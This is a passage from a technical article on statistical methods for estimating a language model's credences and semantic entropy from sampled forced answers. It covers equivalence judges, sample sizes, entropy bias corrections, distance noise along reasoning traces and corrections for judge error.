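Chejarla also drew 200 of the 9,812 pairs that the entailment model joined and rated them by hand. Of these, 175 were acceptable, such as "yale" and "yale university", 9 were debatable and 16 were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". The 8% error rate comes from one rater, and with 200 pairs the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. Chejarla checked only pairs that the model joined, so the audit doesn't measure how many matching answers stayed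 apart.

The entailment model repaired many wrong splits and created far fewer wrong merges, but detection still got slightly worse. A few merges between large clusters may have outweighed many repairs to small ones. Chejarla did not test how the wrong merges affected each method, and warns that a larger entailment model might behave differently.

Hoche and colleagues found much larger effects when they replaced an entailment model with their retrained encoder. For entropy computed from counts, the average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over 18 combinations of model and question set, and from 0.58 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. Answer length probably explains part of the difference. Hoche and colleagues placed no limit on length or form, while Chejarla asked for a short answer on its own line, which leaves fewer splits to repair.

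Forced answers from a well-designed prompt are more like Chejarla's, so a better judge will probably help less with them than with full-sentence answers.

### Detecting wrong answers is a different test

Most studies choose a grouping method by how well the resulting entropy detects wrong answers, but good detection doesn't show that the credences are accurate.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers. If splits halved the leading credence on every question, the ranking by that credence and its AUROC would stay the same. Splits could even raise AUROC if a model phrases its wrong answers in more varied ways than its correct ones. A judge that is too strict would then split the wrong answers more often, and the inflated entropy would make them easier to detect.

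This could help explain a result from Hoche and colleagues. As they raised their encoder's similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC for detecting errors rose steadily from 0.66 to 0.75. Changing the threshold can change the clusters and therefore the credences. The strictest threshold detected errors best, but it may not have grouped the answers best.

Two other results make the same point more directly:

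- Pishehvar and colleagues tried to predict a small model's mistakes on artificial arithmetic problems. The entropy of its answers had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A score based only on the number of digits and operations in the question had 0.84 and 0.83, although it contains no information about the model's answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, entropy did much better than a similar difficulty score, with 0.87 against 0.65.
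- Chejarla found that replacing some of a model's samples with answers from a different model raised the AUROC by 1.7 to 4.0 points. The shares in the mixed sample describe an average of two models, so they detect errors better while being worse estimates of the first model's credences.

The same caution applies to evidence about the direction of the error. Grewal and colleagues report that their embedding method recognised 74–78% of correct answers on one question set, compared with 56–67% for semantic entropy, and infer that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. But they chose a separate threshold for each method, so a uniform overestimate would not change these rates. Semantic entropy also accepted fewer wrong answers. Their worked examples are better evidence of splits than these rates.

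Calibration is not a sufficient test either, because an accurate estimate of a badly calibrated model's credences will also be badly calibrated. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a score which always equals a model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any single question. Lamb and colleagues improve calibration by tuning the sampling temperature on questions with known answers. This can correct an overconfident model, but the resulting shares no longer estimate the model's own distribution unless the best temperature is 1.

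Matta and colleagues propose a test that does not require knowing the correct answers. They used questions that require two steps, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace, and reasoned that a model should be at least as confident once it has been told the answer to the first step. With sixteen answers per question and a language model as the judge, the largest share fell on 31% of questions when the model was given that answer, even though the shares had an AUROC of 0.83 on a separate set of factual questions.

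That figure is hard to interpret. With so few draws, chance alone would produce some violations, and grouping errors could produce more. The rule also has exceptions. For example, a model may assign high credence to the wrong author and to that person's birthplace. If the prompt then names the right author, whose birthplace the model can't recall, its confidence in its birthplace answer can reasonably fall.

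A direct test would have people group the distinct strings from a sample of positions, then compare the credence each answer gets from their clusters with the credence it gets from the judge's. The differences would show how large the errors are, which way they go and whether they change along the trace. McCabe and colleagues collected the human groupings needed to measure the size and direction of the errors, but they report agreement about pairs and about whole groupings, not errors in the credences.

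## How many forced answers are needed at each position?

Twenty forced answers are usually enough to identify the most probable answer, but estimating a credence to within about 0.10 takes roughly a hundred. Estimating entropies, small changes between positions or the credences of rare answers often takes more. The calculations below assume independent draws at a temperature of 1 and, unless stated otherwise, correct grouping.

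### One credence

If a researcher picks an answer such as Melbourne before looking at the sample, its share is an unbiased estimate of its credence, so only random error remains. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the true credence and n the number of draws. At a credence of 0.60, it is 0.11 with 20 draws and 0.05 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many draws.

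If 12 of 20 answers are Melbourne, the 95% confidence interval for its credence runs from 0.39 to 0.78, using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. The ranking of the answers is more certain than this interval suggests. If the true credences are 0.60 for Melbourne, 0.30 for Canberra and 0.10 for Sydney, Canberra gets more answers than Melbourne in about 6% of samples of 20, and the two tie in another 3%.

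The leading answer's share is biased upwards because the researcher picks that answer after seeing the counts. If two answers each have a credence of 0.50, the larger share averages 0.59 with twenty draws and 0.69 with four. A plot of the leading share therefore makes a model look too confident, especially where it is undecided. Tracking the same named answer throughout the trace avoids this bias.

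### Answers that never come up

An answer with credence p is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability, and the standard error for a credence of 0.60, for numbers of draws that published studies have used.

| Draws | Standard error at 0.60 | Chance of missing an answer with credence 0.10 | Credence 0.05 | Credence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
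| 8 | 0.17 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.05 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

An estimate of zero means little in a small sample. If an answer is absent from twenty draws, its credence could still be as high as 0.14 at the 95% confidence level. With larger samples, this limit is close to 3/n, or 0.03 for a hundred draws. The same limit applies when all the draws agree, so if all twenty answers are Melbourne, other cities could still have a total credence as high as 0.14.

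### Why the plug-in entropy is too low

Unbiased shares do not give an unbiased entropy. As Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, which means that random errors in the shares lower it on average. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, give the classical approximation for the shortfall:

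shortfall ≈ (K − 1) / (2n) nats,

where K is the number of possible meanings. For three cities and twenty draws it is 0.05 nats, which is small next to an entropy of 0.90. With ten meanings, it would be about 0.23.

The approximation holds only when n is large relative to K. Suppose a model has fifty equally likely answers, so the true entropy is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The plug-in entropy from ten draws can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and averages 2.18. The formula would add 2.45, giving 4.63 nats, which is above the maximum of 3.91 for fifty answers. The researcher usually doesn't know K either, and the number of meanings found omits any that weren't sampled.

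*Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) attributes most of the error in entropy estimates from small samples to missing answers. The function −p × ln p rises steeply near zero, so even improbable answers add a good deal to the entropy. An answer with a credence of 0.05 contributes 0.15 nats, all of which is missing from the estimate if the answer never comes up.

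### Good–Turing and Chao–Shen

It is possible to estimate the missing mass without knowing what the missing answers are. The Good–Turing method uses singletons, which are meanings that came up exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (number of singletons) / n.

A draw's meaning is missing from the rest of the sample only if the draw is a singleton, so the share of singletons estimates how often another draw would bring a new meaning. Strictly, the estimate is for a sample of n − 1 draws. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that the resulting bias is at most 1/n. Random error is a bigger concern. For the least favourable distributions, the mean squared error is at least about 0.61/n, which for ten draws means a typical error of about 0.25.

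One minus the missing mass is the coverage, the total probability of the meanings already found. The Chao–Shen correction uses the estimated coverage C to adjust the entropy in two steps. It multiplies each share by C to make room for missing answers, which gives an adjusted share q. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with probability q appears at all in n draws:

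H = −Σ q × ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), summed over the meanings found.

If a meaning had a 50% chance of appearing, dividing its contribution by 0.5 doubles it to account for a similar meaning that did not appear.

Suppose ten forced answers fall into five clusters with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the ten answers are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3 and the coverage is 0.7.

| Count | Share | Adjusted share q | −q × ln q | Chance of appearing | Contribution |
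|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.987 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.275 | 0.779 | 0.353 |
| 1 (each of three) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |

The contributions add up to 1.81 nats, compared with a plug-in entropy of 1.36.

The adjusted shares are useful for estimating the entropy, but they are not better estimates of the credences. The leading answer's share of 0.50 is a reasonable estimate if the researcher chose that answer in advance, and the sample gives no reason to lower it to 0.35. Most of the missing mass should probably come out of the singletons' shares of 0.10, which may be much too high. It is sensible to report the ordinary shares with the estimated missing mass next to them.

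The method is unreliable when every draw is a singleton and when none is. In the first case, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined, so Arora and colleagues count one singleton fewer. For ten draws that all differ in meaning, this gives 4.8 nats, the entropy of about 120 equally likely answers. In the second case, the estimated missing mass is zero, although rare answers may well be missing. If all the draws have the same meaning, the corrected entropy and the plug-in estimate are both zero.

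### Tests on language models

McCabe and colleagues tested these estimators on ordinary answers from five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. For each question, they estimated the entropy from ten draws and compared it with a reference value from a hundred draws weighted by string probabilities. They also tested their own "hybrid" estimator, which uses the Chao–Shen formula but estimates coverage as the number of meanings found divided by the estimated total number of meanings.

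The hybrid estimator uses the larger of two estimates of that total. The first is a Good–Turing estimate. The second is a graded count of clusters, computed from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. When no two answers fall in the same cluster, the hybrid uses only the graded count, so it still gives a value.

The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over the five models.

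| Question set | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general questions) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every set, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the typical error falls from about 1.3 nats to 0.9, and an error of 0.9 nats would hide most changes along a trace. The reference also has the downward bias of any plug-in estimate, though a hundred draws reduce it, so the true errors may be larger.

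The hybrid's justification also has a gap, because McCabe and colleagues describe coverage as the fraction of possible meanings found, but Good–Turing estimates the combined probability of the meanings found. The two are equal when all meanings are equally likely. If a model has one answer with a credence of 0.90 and ten with 0.01 each, finding only the first gives a coverage of 0.90 by probability and 0.09 by number. The estimated total is therefore better treated as a step in the calculation than as a count of the model's possible answers.

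The correction fails most clearly when a very rare answer appears early. On three POTATO questions, one model gave only two meanings in a hundred draws, and both appeared in the first ten. The hybrid entropy was about ten times the reference or more. For example, with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, the true entropy is 0.06 nats. If the rare answer comes up once in ten draws, which happens 9% of the time, the plug-in estimate is already too high at 0.33, and Chao–Shen raises it to 0.53.

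### SENECA

SENECA, the estimator that McCabe and Huang propose, relies less on singletons. It searches for a value of the missing mass that is consistent with all the counts. The method starts from a trial value m, multiplies the observed shares by 1 − m, and divides m equally among an estimated number v of missing meanings. From these probabilities, it computes how much mass a sample of n draws would miss on average:

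μ(m) = Σ q × (1 − q)ⁿ + m × (1 − m/v)ⁿ, with q = (1 − m) × share, summed over the meanings found.

The estimate is the m for which μ(m) = m. For the counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, if we assume three missing meanings, the solution is about 0.24, below the Good–Turing value of 0.30. SENECA then uses this solution in the Chao–Shen formula, which gives 1.80 nats, almost the same entropy as before.

McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten draws from 72 known distributions, so they could measure errors exactly. The distributions came from eight families and had 2 to 50 possible outcomes. The table gives the range of typical errors across the families. James–Stein is an older method that moves the shares towards equal values.

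| Estimator | Up to 10 outcomes | 20 to 50 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.33–0.37 | 0.81–1.39 |
| James–Stein | 0.26–0.32 | 0.67–1.35 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.25–0.33 | 0.57–0.74 |
| SENECA | 0.25–0.33 | 0.49–0.60 |

With few outcomes, the choice of correction makes little difference, and James–Stein beats SENECA for several of the more uneven families. SENECA does better when there are more possible answers than draws. If all the answers in a sample have the same meaning, SENECA doesn't help because it equals the plug-in estimate.

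The gain nearly disappears on language models' answers. When McCabe and Huang used entropy to detect wrong answers, the AUROCs of SENECA, Chao–Shen, James–Stein and two other corrections were within 0.0006 of each other. In *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, Ma and Yang (2025) tested another estimator that allows for missing meanings. Its AUROC was higher than plug-in entropy's in nine of twelve combinations of model and question set and lower in three, with differences between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points. Neither test measured how accurate the entropy estimate is at a single position.

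### Adding imaginary draws

Bayesian methods give an uncertainty for the entropy as well as an estimate. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, begin with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over possible sets of credences. Its effect is to add α imaginary draws to every meaning:

smoothed credence(c) = (n(c) + α) / (n + K × α).

After the real draws, many sets of credences are still plausible. The average of their entropies is the estimate, and the variance of these entropies measures the estimate's uncertainty. Sampling can stop once this variance is low enough.

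When string probabilities are available, they set a lower bound on each meaning's credence. Ciosek and colleagues rule out any set of credences that violates these bounds, and they describe this restriction as essential to their results.

The weakness of this estimate is that it depends on K, the number of possible meanings we allow for. With α = 0.5 and three possible cities, Melbourne's credence falls only from 0.60 to 0.58. With a hundred possible cities, the same α would lower it to 0.18, because the imaginary draws would outnumber the real ones. Ciosek and colleagues learn how many meanings are typical from a separate set of questions. That approach may not suit a reasoning trace, where the number of plausible answers can shrink from one position to the next.

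### False singletons

All these corrections assume that the clusters are correct. When a judge fails to match an unusual wording to other answers with the same meaning, it often leaves that answer in its own cluster. Good–Turing then counts that cluster as evidence of meanings not yet sampled, so the correction enlarges the grouping error.

In the invented sample about Australia, three of the twelve Melbourne answers use wordings that appear only once: "the city of Melbourne", "MELBOURNE" and "Melbourne, not Canberra". The table shows what happens if the judge separates all three from the other Melbourne answers.

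| Grouping | Counts | Estimated missing mass | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12, 6, 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Three false singletons | 9, 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 1.66 |

The split raises the plug-in entropy by 0.50 nats and the corrected entropy by 0.73 nats. The hybrid estimator does not prevent this inflation, because it uses the larger of its two totals. It therefore cannot fall below the inflated Good–Turing figure unless every draw is a singleton.

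The test by McCabe and colleagues could not measure this effect because the same kind of judge grouped both the ten draws and the reference. Singletons are usually few, so reading them before applying a correction is worthwhile. If most are new wordings of a common answer, fixing the clusters will improve the estimate more than any formula.

### Change that is only sampling noise

Comparing positions needs more draws than estimating a credence at one of them, because both samples contain errors. Even if the credences stay at exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 from one sentence to the next, single draws at neighbouring positions differ 54% of the time, just like two draws with the same prompt:

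1 − (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.54.

If sampling noise keeps changing the answer, a study that dates the model's decision by the last change will place the decision near the end of almost any trace. Datta and colleagues sampled one search query at each position, so this noise may have made the model seem to settle on a query later than it did.

The standard error of the difference between two credences near 0.60 is 0.15 with twenty draws at each position and 0.07 with a hundred, so chance alone often produces changes of up to about 0.30 and 0.14 respectively. A researcher needs about 380 draws at each position to detect a real fall from 0.60 to 0.50 four times out of five.

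Longer traces also produce more false positives. The traces in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences. In a trace of that length, testing each pair of neighbouring sentences at a 5% error rate would flag about seven changes even if nothing had changed. These errors tend to come in pairs, because an unusual sample at one position looks like a jump followed by a return.

Estimates of changes in entropy are also unreliable, because the plug-in bias differs between positions. With twenty draws, the plug-in estimate is too low by about 0.25 nats where the model has eleven possible answers and 0.03 where it has two, so it would understate how far entropy falls from the first position to the second. Arora and colleagues give an example from linguistics, where researchers had measured the link between nouns and adjectives as a difference between two entropies. For Italian, the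 estimated link fell from 20.0% of its maximum to 11.4% when they used a better estimator.

### KL divergence

To compare whole distributions, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the forced answers before and after each sentence. For two sets of credences P and Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c)), summed over all meanings c.

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so sampling error makes an unchanged distribution look as if it has changed. If two samples of n draws come from the same distribution over K meanings, the divergence computed from their observed frequencies is expected to be roughly (K − 1)/n. With three meanings, that is 0.10 nats for twenty draws and 0.02 for a hundred. For the same number of draws, a position with many possible meanings will therefore seem to change more on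 average than a position with few, even when neither has changed.

KL is infinite if an answer appears in the first sample but not in the second. In the Australian example, this happens with Sydney in about 11% of pairs of twenty-draw samples. Even with a hundred draws at each position, it happens 23% of the time with an answer whose credence is 0.01.

Adding imaginary draws to every count keeps the KL divergence finite, but its value then depends on how many we add. Suppose Melbourne, Canberra and Sydney have counts of 12, 6 and 2 at one position and 13, 7 and 0 at the next. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a KL of 0.10 nats, and adding 0.01 gives 0.44. A study that reports smoothed KL should therefore state the constant and use the same list of meanings at every position.

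Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between credences, needs no smoothing. It is 0.10 for these counts. It too tends to be above zero even when the credences have not changed, averaging about 0.16 for twenty draws and 0.07 for a hundred in the Australian example.

Estimating even a single distribution with low KL can take many draws. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of draws needed to keep the expected KL between the true and estimated distributions below 0.25 is at least proportional to the number of possible outcomes.

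Discarding draws makes these problems worse. Bogdan and colleagues also measured each sentence's effect with free continuations, keeping only those in which the model replaced the sentence with a different one. They warn that the estimates vary a lot when fewer than about ten usable samples remain.

### A no-change baseline

Because every distance is above zero by chance, an observed value needs a comparison with what an unchanged distribution would produce. A permutation test provides one:

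1. Compute the distance between the samples at two positions.
2. Put all the answers from both positions together, shuffle them, and divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these groups, and repeat the shuffling perhaps a thousand times.
4. Treat the observed distance as evidence of change only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

The test works for any measure, including smoothed KL, and automatically accounts for the number of meanings. Testing a whole trace requires a stricter threshold because it involves many comparisons.

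In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the variation along a trace is sampling noise. They gave multiple-choice questions to two 8-billion-parameter models and counted the final answers of free continuations. For two questions, they drew 1,000 samples at each position, divided them into separate subsets and measured the total variation distance between subsets from the same position. The distances were within 2% of what independent draws would produce, and fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples in each subset. The same should hold for forced answers drawn independently from the same text.

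With hundreds of samples, most of the apparent movement between positions disappeared. The curves became nearly flat, with sudden jumps at a few points.

### Smoothing along the trace

If credences are stable between jumps, answers sampled at one position also help estimate the credences at nearby positions. Bigelow and colleagues first use a change-point method to find where the distribution jumps. Between jumps, they combine each position's counts with those of its neighbours, giving nearer positions more weight. They choose the settings by checking how well part of the sample predicts the rest. In an earlier study, Bigelow and colleagues used Bayesian change-point models to test whether jumps were real.

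For the reasoning model, sampled at every sentence, five draws per position with smoothing were as accurate as almost five times as many without it. Thirty smoothed draws were equivalent to about three times as many unsmoothed ones, and a hundred to only 10% more. In one case, smoothing across a jump raised the error from 0.009 to 0.272, so it is important to locate the jumps first.

The smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw shares near the largest jumps (a total variation distance of at least 0.20), which are the most important positions. Their 90% intervals were also far too narrow, containing the true value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used for development, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them. An interval from the raw counts is safer for a credence at a single position.

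Forced answers may also change less smoothly from position to position than final answers do. When the model writes out a calculation it was almost certain to make, the final answers of free continuations hardly change, but the forced answer can change at once. A stated answer can also cause a brief jump, because the model repeats it. Smoothing could spread such a jump over several positions or remove it. Before smoothing, researchers should therefore draw a few hundred forced answers at every position of some sample traces and check whether the credences are flat between jumps.

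## Can the errors of an imperfect judge be corrected?

If a researcher knows how often an equivalence judge makes each kind of mistake, they can use simple algebra to remove the resulting bias from a credence. It is harder to find error rates that hold for the answers in question.

### One named answer

Suppose a judge compares every forced answer with "Melbourne". It recognises an answer that means Melbourne with probability 0.85 and wrongly accepts any other answer with probability 0.05. If Melbourne's true credence is 0.60, the share of answers that the judge accepts is, on average,

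0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.53.

Write q for the rate of false acceptance, here 0.05, and Δ for the gap between the two acceptance rates, here 0.80. The observed share is then q + Δ × credence on average, and solving for the credence gives the correction:

credence = (observed share − q) / Δ = (0.53 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.60.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and shows that it is unbiased if the two rates are exactly right.

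An imperfect judge overstates low credences and understates high ones. With the rates above, the two errors cancel at a credence of 0.25. Canberra's 0.30 appears as 0.29 and Sydney's 0.10 as 0.13, while Melbourne's credence appears 0.07 too low. A judge can therefore look unbiased at one position and be clearly biased at another, even though its error rates are the same at both.

### Small samples

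Dividing by 0.80 removes the bias but increases the random error by a quarter. It can also push the estimate below 0 or above 1. If the judge accepts none of twenty answers, the corrected credence is −0.06, which happens in about 6% of samples when the true credence is 0.10. If the judge accepts eighteen, the corrected credence is 1.06. When the true credence is 0.95, the estimate exceeds 1 in about 24% of samples.

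With few draws, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) for a true credence of 0.60, assuming the researcher knows the judge's rates exactly.

| Draws | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The two methods break even at about 29 draws. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists faced the same problem long ago.

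Replacing a single corrected credence of −0.06 with 0 is sensible, and Lee and colleagues likewise cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1. But a researcher who averages over many positions or traces should average the raw corrected values, because raising only the negative ones to zero would make rare answers look more common than they are.

### Error rates from hand-labelled answers

In practice, nobody knows the rates exactly. The researcher has to estimate them by labelling some answers by hand, which adds random error of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected credence p:

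variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × q(1 − q)/m₀ + p² × h(1 − h)/m₁] / Δ².

Here o is the observed share among n draws, and h is the rate at which the judge recognises the answer, 0.85 in the example. The hand-labelled set contains m₁ answers that mean Melbourne and m₀ that do not. With a hundred draws, the standard error is 0.06 if the judge's rates are known exactly. It rises to 0.07 if they are estimated from fifty labelled answers of each kind, and to 0.11 with ten of each.

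Most of the added error comes from the answers that mean Melbourne, because their term is six times as large as the other when m₀ and m₁ are equal. Giving these answers more of the labels therefore reduces the error. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten answers of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels according to the error rates found.

Even with unlimited draws, a 95% interval narrower than 0.1 would require about 260 labelled answers in this example, half of each kind. Lee and colleagues get about 200 for a judge with acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.30 and an observed share of 0.30. But their corrected value is zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes part of it.

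*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an example of a correction based on too few labels. The paper examines whether titles recommended by language models exist in a given catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, it used only three labelled examples to estimate how well the judge recognised titles that were not in the catalogue. After the correction, three of the four rates for MovieLens were below zero.

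### Pairs of answers

The same algebra works when the judge compares sampled answers with each other. Suppose it accepts a pair with the same meaning with probability q + Δ and a pair with different meanings with probability q. Two independent draws both mean c with probability credence(c)², so the expected share of pairs judged equivalent is

q + Δ × Σ credence(c)², summed over all meanings c.

With credences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. At the error rates used above, the judge accepts 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.418 of the pairs on average, and the correction (0.418 − 0.05) / 0.80 recovers 0.46. The calculation should leave out pairs of an answer with itself, because these always match and would raise the result.

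The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 1/3 when three answers are equally likely. Like entropy, it does not show which answer is ahead, or even whether there is a clear favourite, since credences of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 also give 0.46.

### From pairs to larger groups

Larger groups of answers distinguish those two cases. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, first convert each verdict into a centred score:

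score = (verdict − q) / Δ, where the verdict is 1 for "equivalent" and 0 otherwise.

In the example, a pair scores 1.19 if the judge accepts it and −0.06 if the judge rejects it. The score averages exactly 1 for pairs with the same meaning and 0 for all others. To test whether three answers share a meaning, one can multiply the score of the first and second by the score of the second and third. If the judge's errors are independent, this product averages 1 when all three match and 0 when they do not.

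Its average over many groups of three estimates the sum of the cubed credences, which is 0.244 for the first set of credences and 0.221 for the set with two equal leaders. With at most K possible meanings, groups of up to K answers determine all the credences. For three meanings, sums of 0.46 and 0.244 lead to the equation

z³ − z² + 0.27z − 0.018 = 0,

whose solutions are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The names are still missing, so someone must look at the answers to find out that 0.60 belongs to Melbourne.

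### Weak judges and rare meanings

Yu and Liu use this method to find the smallest error that any estimate of semantic entropy can guarantee when the judge is very weak. They assume that the judge makes mistakes independently, at known rates that are the same for all pairs.

They found that the difficulty depends on how many meanings can be rare. A meaning with a credence of 0.01 contributes 0.046 nats to the entropy but only 0.0001 to the sum of squares and 0.000001 to the sum of cubes. Noise in the verdicts easily hides such small contributions to the sums, so the entropy can change noticeably while the averages computed from the verdicts hardly change.

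For n answers, they measure the information in the verdicts by

N = n^K × Δ^(2K − 2).

If no meaning can be rare, halving the typical error takes about four times as many answers (N). If one meaning can be rare, it takes slightly more than that. If two can be rare, it takes 16 times as many answers, and if three can, it takes 64 times as many. Using a weaker judge, which has a smaller Δ, also requires many more answers. With three possible meanings, the number of answers required for any useful estimate grows about 22-fold when Δ becomes ten times smaller.

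These results describe how errors shrink when the sample is very large and the judge is so weak that n × Δ² is close to zero. With twenty answers and a Δ of 0.80, n × Δ² is 12.8. To bring it down to 0.1, the judge would have to accept about 12% of matching pairs and 5% of the others. The results therefore do not give the error of a good judge on twenty answers. For such a judge, the small number of answers is usually the main source of error, as in the previous section's calculations.

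### Clusters from all the verdicts

A better judge's verdicts contain enough information to recover the clusters themselves. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, has the judge compare every pair of answers and then applies spectral clustering. This method treats the answers as points in a network, links those the judge accepts as equivalent, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network to find groups with many internal links. A researcher can then read the answers in each group to identify their shared meaning, so the method gives a credence for each meaning as well as an entropy.

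Using all the verdicts helps because no single mistake decides which group an answer joins. In the sample with twelve answers for Melbourne, six for Canberra and two for Sydney, a typical Melbourne answer would match about nine of the eleven other Melbourne answers and fewer than one of the remaining eight. Connected components would fail badly on this sample because it contains 108 pairs with different meanings. A false acceptance rate of 0.05 would create about five false links, and two links between different pairs of cities can merge all three.

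Small clusters are harder to recover. Each Sydney answer has the same meaning as only one other answer, and the judge would mistakenly match it with an average of 0.9 answers that name other cities. Liu proves that the estimate converges to the true entropy only if no cluster is too small. The method also requires the number of clusters in advance, although cross-validation can estimate it.

### Errors that depend on the pair

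Real judges probably confuse some answers more often than others. Suppose the judge accepts Canberra and Sydney as equivalent with probability 0.45, but still accepts other mismatched pairs with probability 0.05. The observed share of accepted pairs rises from 0.418 to 0.442, and the ordinary correction gives 0.49 instead of 0.46. Swapping the credences for Melbourne and Sydney would raise the corrected value to 0.64, although the true sum of squares would still be 0.46.

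In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study judges whose error rate depends on which two meanings they compare. They consider three meanings and assume that the researcher knows the error rate for every pair. Because the rates differ, the verdicts can carry information about which meaning has which credence.

However, very different distributions can also give the same averages. For one judge in the paper, credences of about 0.01, 0.71 and 0.27 give the same averages as 0.16, 0.01 and 0.83 if the method links at most four answers at a time. The two distributions favour different meanings, and their entropies are 0.65 and 0.48 nats. The method can only distinguish them by linking five answers at a time, and with a weak judge it needs more answers to measure those five-answer averages reliably.

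Liu and colleagues generated judges with random error patterns and found such ambiguous pairs of distributions for 125 of the 168 judges that met their conditions. The error patterns were artificial, so this proportion may not hold for real judges.

Pair-dependent errors also change which distributions are hardest to estimate. When all mismatched pairs have the same error rate and all matching pairs have the same acceptance rate, estimation is hardest if one meaning dominates and the others are rare. When these rates vary between pairs, estimation can be hardest if all three meanings are common, at the point where every answer has the same chance of matching another random answer. Near this point, a shift in the credences and the opposite shift have almost the same effect on the verdicts, but one raises the entropy and the other lowers it.

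These results, too, concern very weak judges and large samples. Liu and colleagues did not analyse what happens when the assumed rates are wrong.

### Verdicts that are not independent

The judge's errors on different pairs of forced answers are probably not independent, because the same strings come up repeatedly. The twenty answers in the Australian example form 190 pairs but contain only ten different strings. If the judge labels "Melbourne" and "Melbourne, Victoria" as different in meaning, it will usually make the same error on all fourteen pairs of those two strings.

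This does not bias the corrected sum of squares, as long as q and Δ are the right averages over all pairs, but it makes the result less certain than 190 independent verdicts would. The method for groups of three is more fragile because it multiplies scores. Suppose that only the wording of the middle answer affects the judge, and that 15% of answers have a wording it never matches with anything, while it always matches the rest correctly. The average acceptance rate for matching pairs would still be 0.85, but the product of the scores for three matching answers would average 1.20 instead of 1.

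### Rates that change along the trace

A correction can also make the model's credences appear to change when they haven't. The judge described earlier, which recognises only the plain word "Melbourne", makes a constant credence of 0.60 appear to rise from 0.35 to 0.55 as the plain word becomes more common.

At the first position, this judge recognises seven of the twelve Melbourne answers, a rate of 0.58. Dividing both shares by this rate gives 0.60 at the first position and 0.94 at the second. The correction fixes the first estimate but increases the error in the second, which was 0.05 before correction. As a result, the false rise between the two positions grows from 0.20 to 0.34.

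Fiedler found the same problem when comparing models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Gemma 4, was much better at grading Qwen's answers (Δ was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +35 points, which is too wide to be useful.

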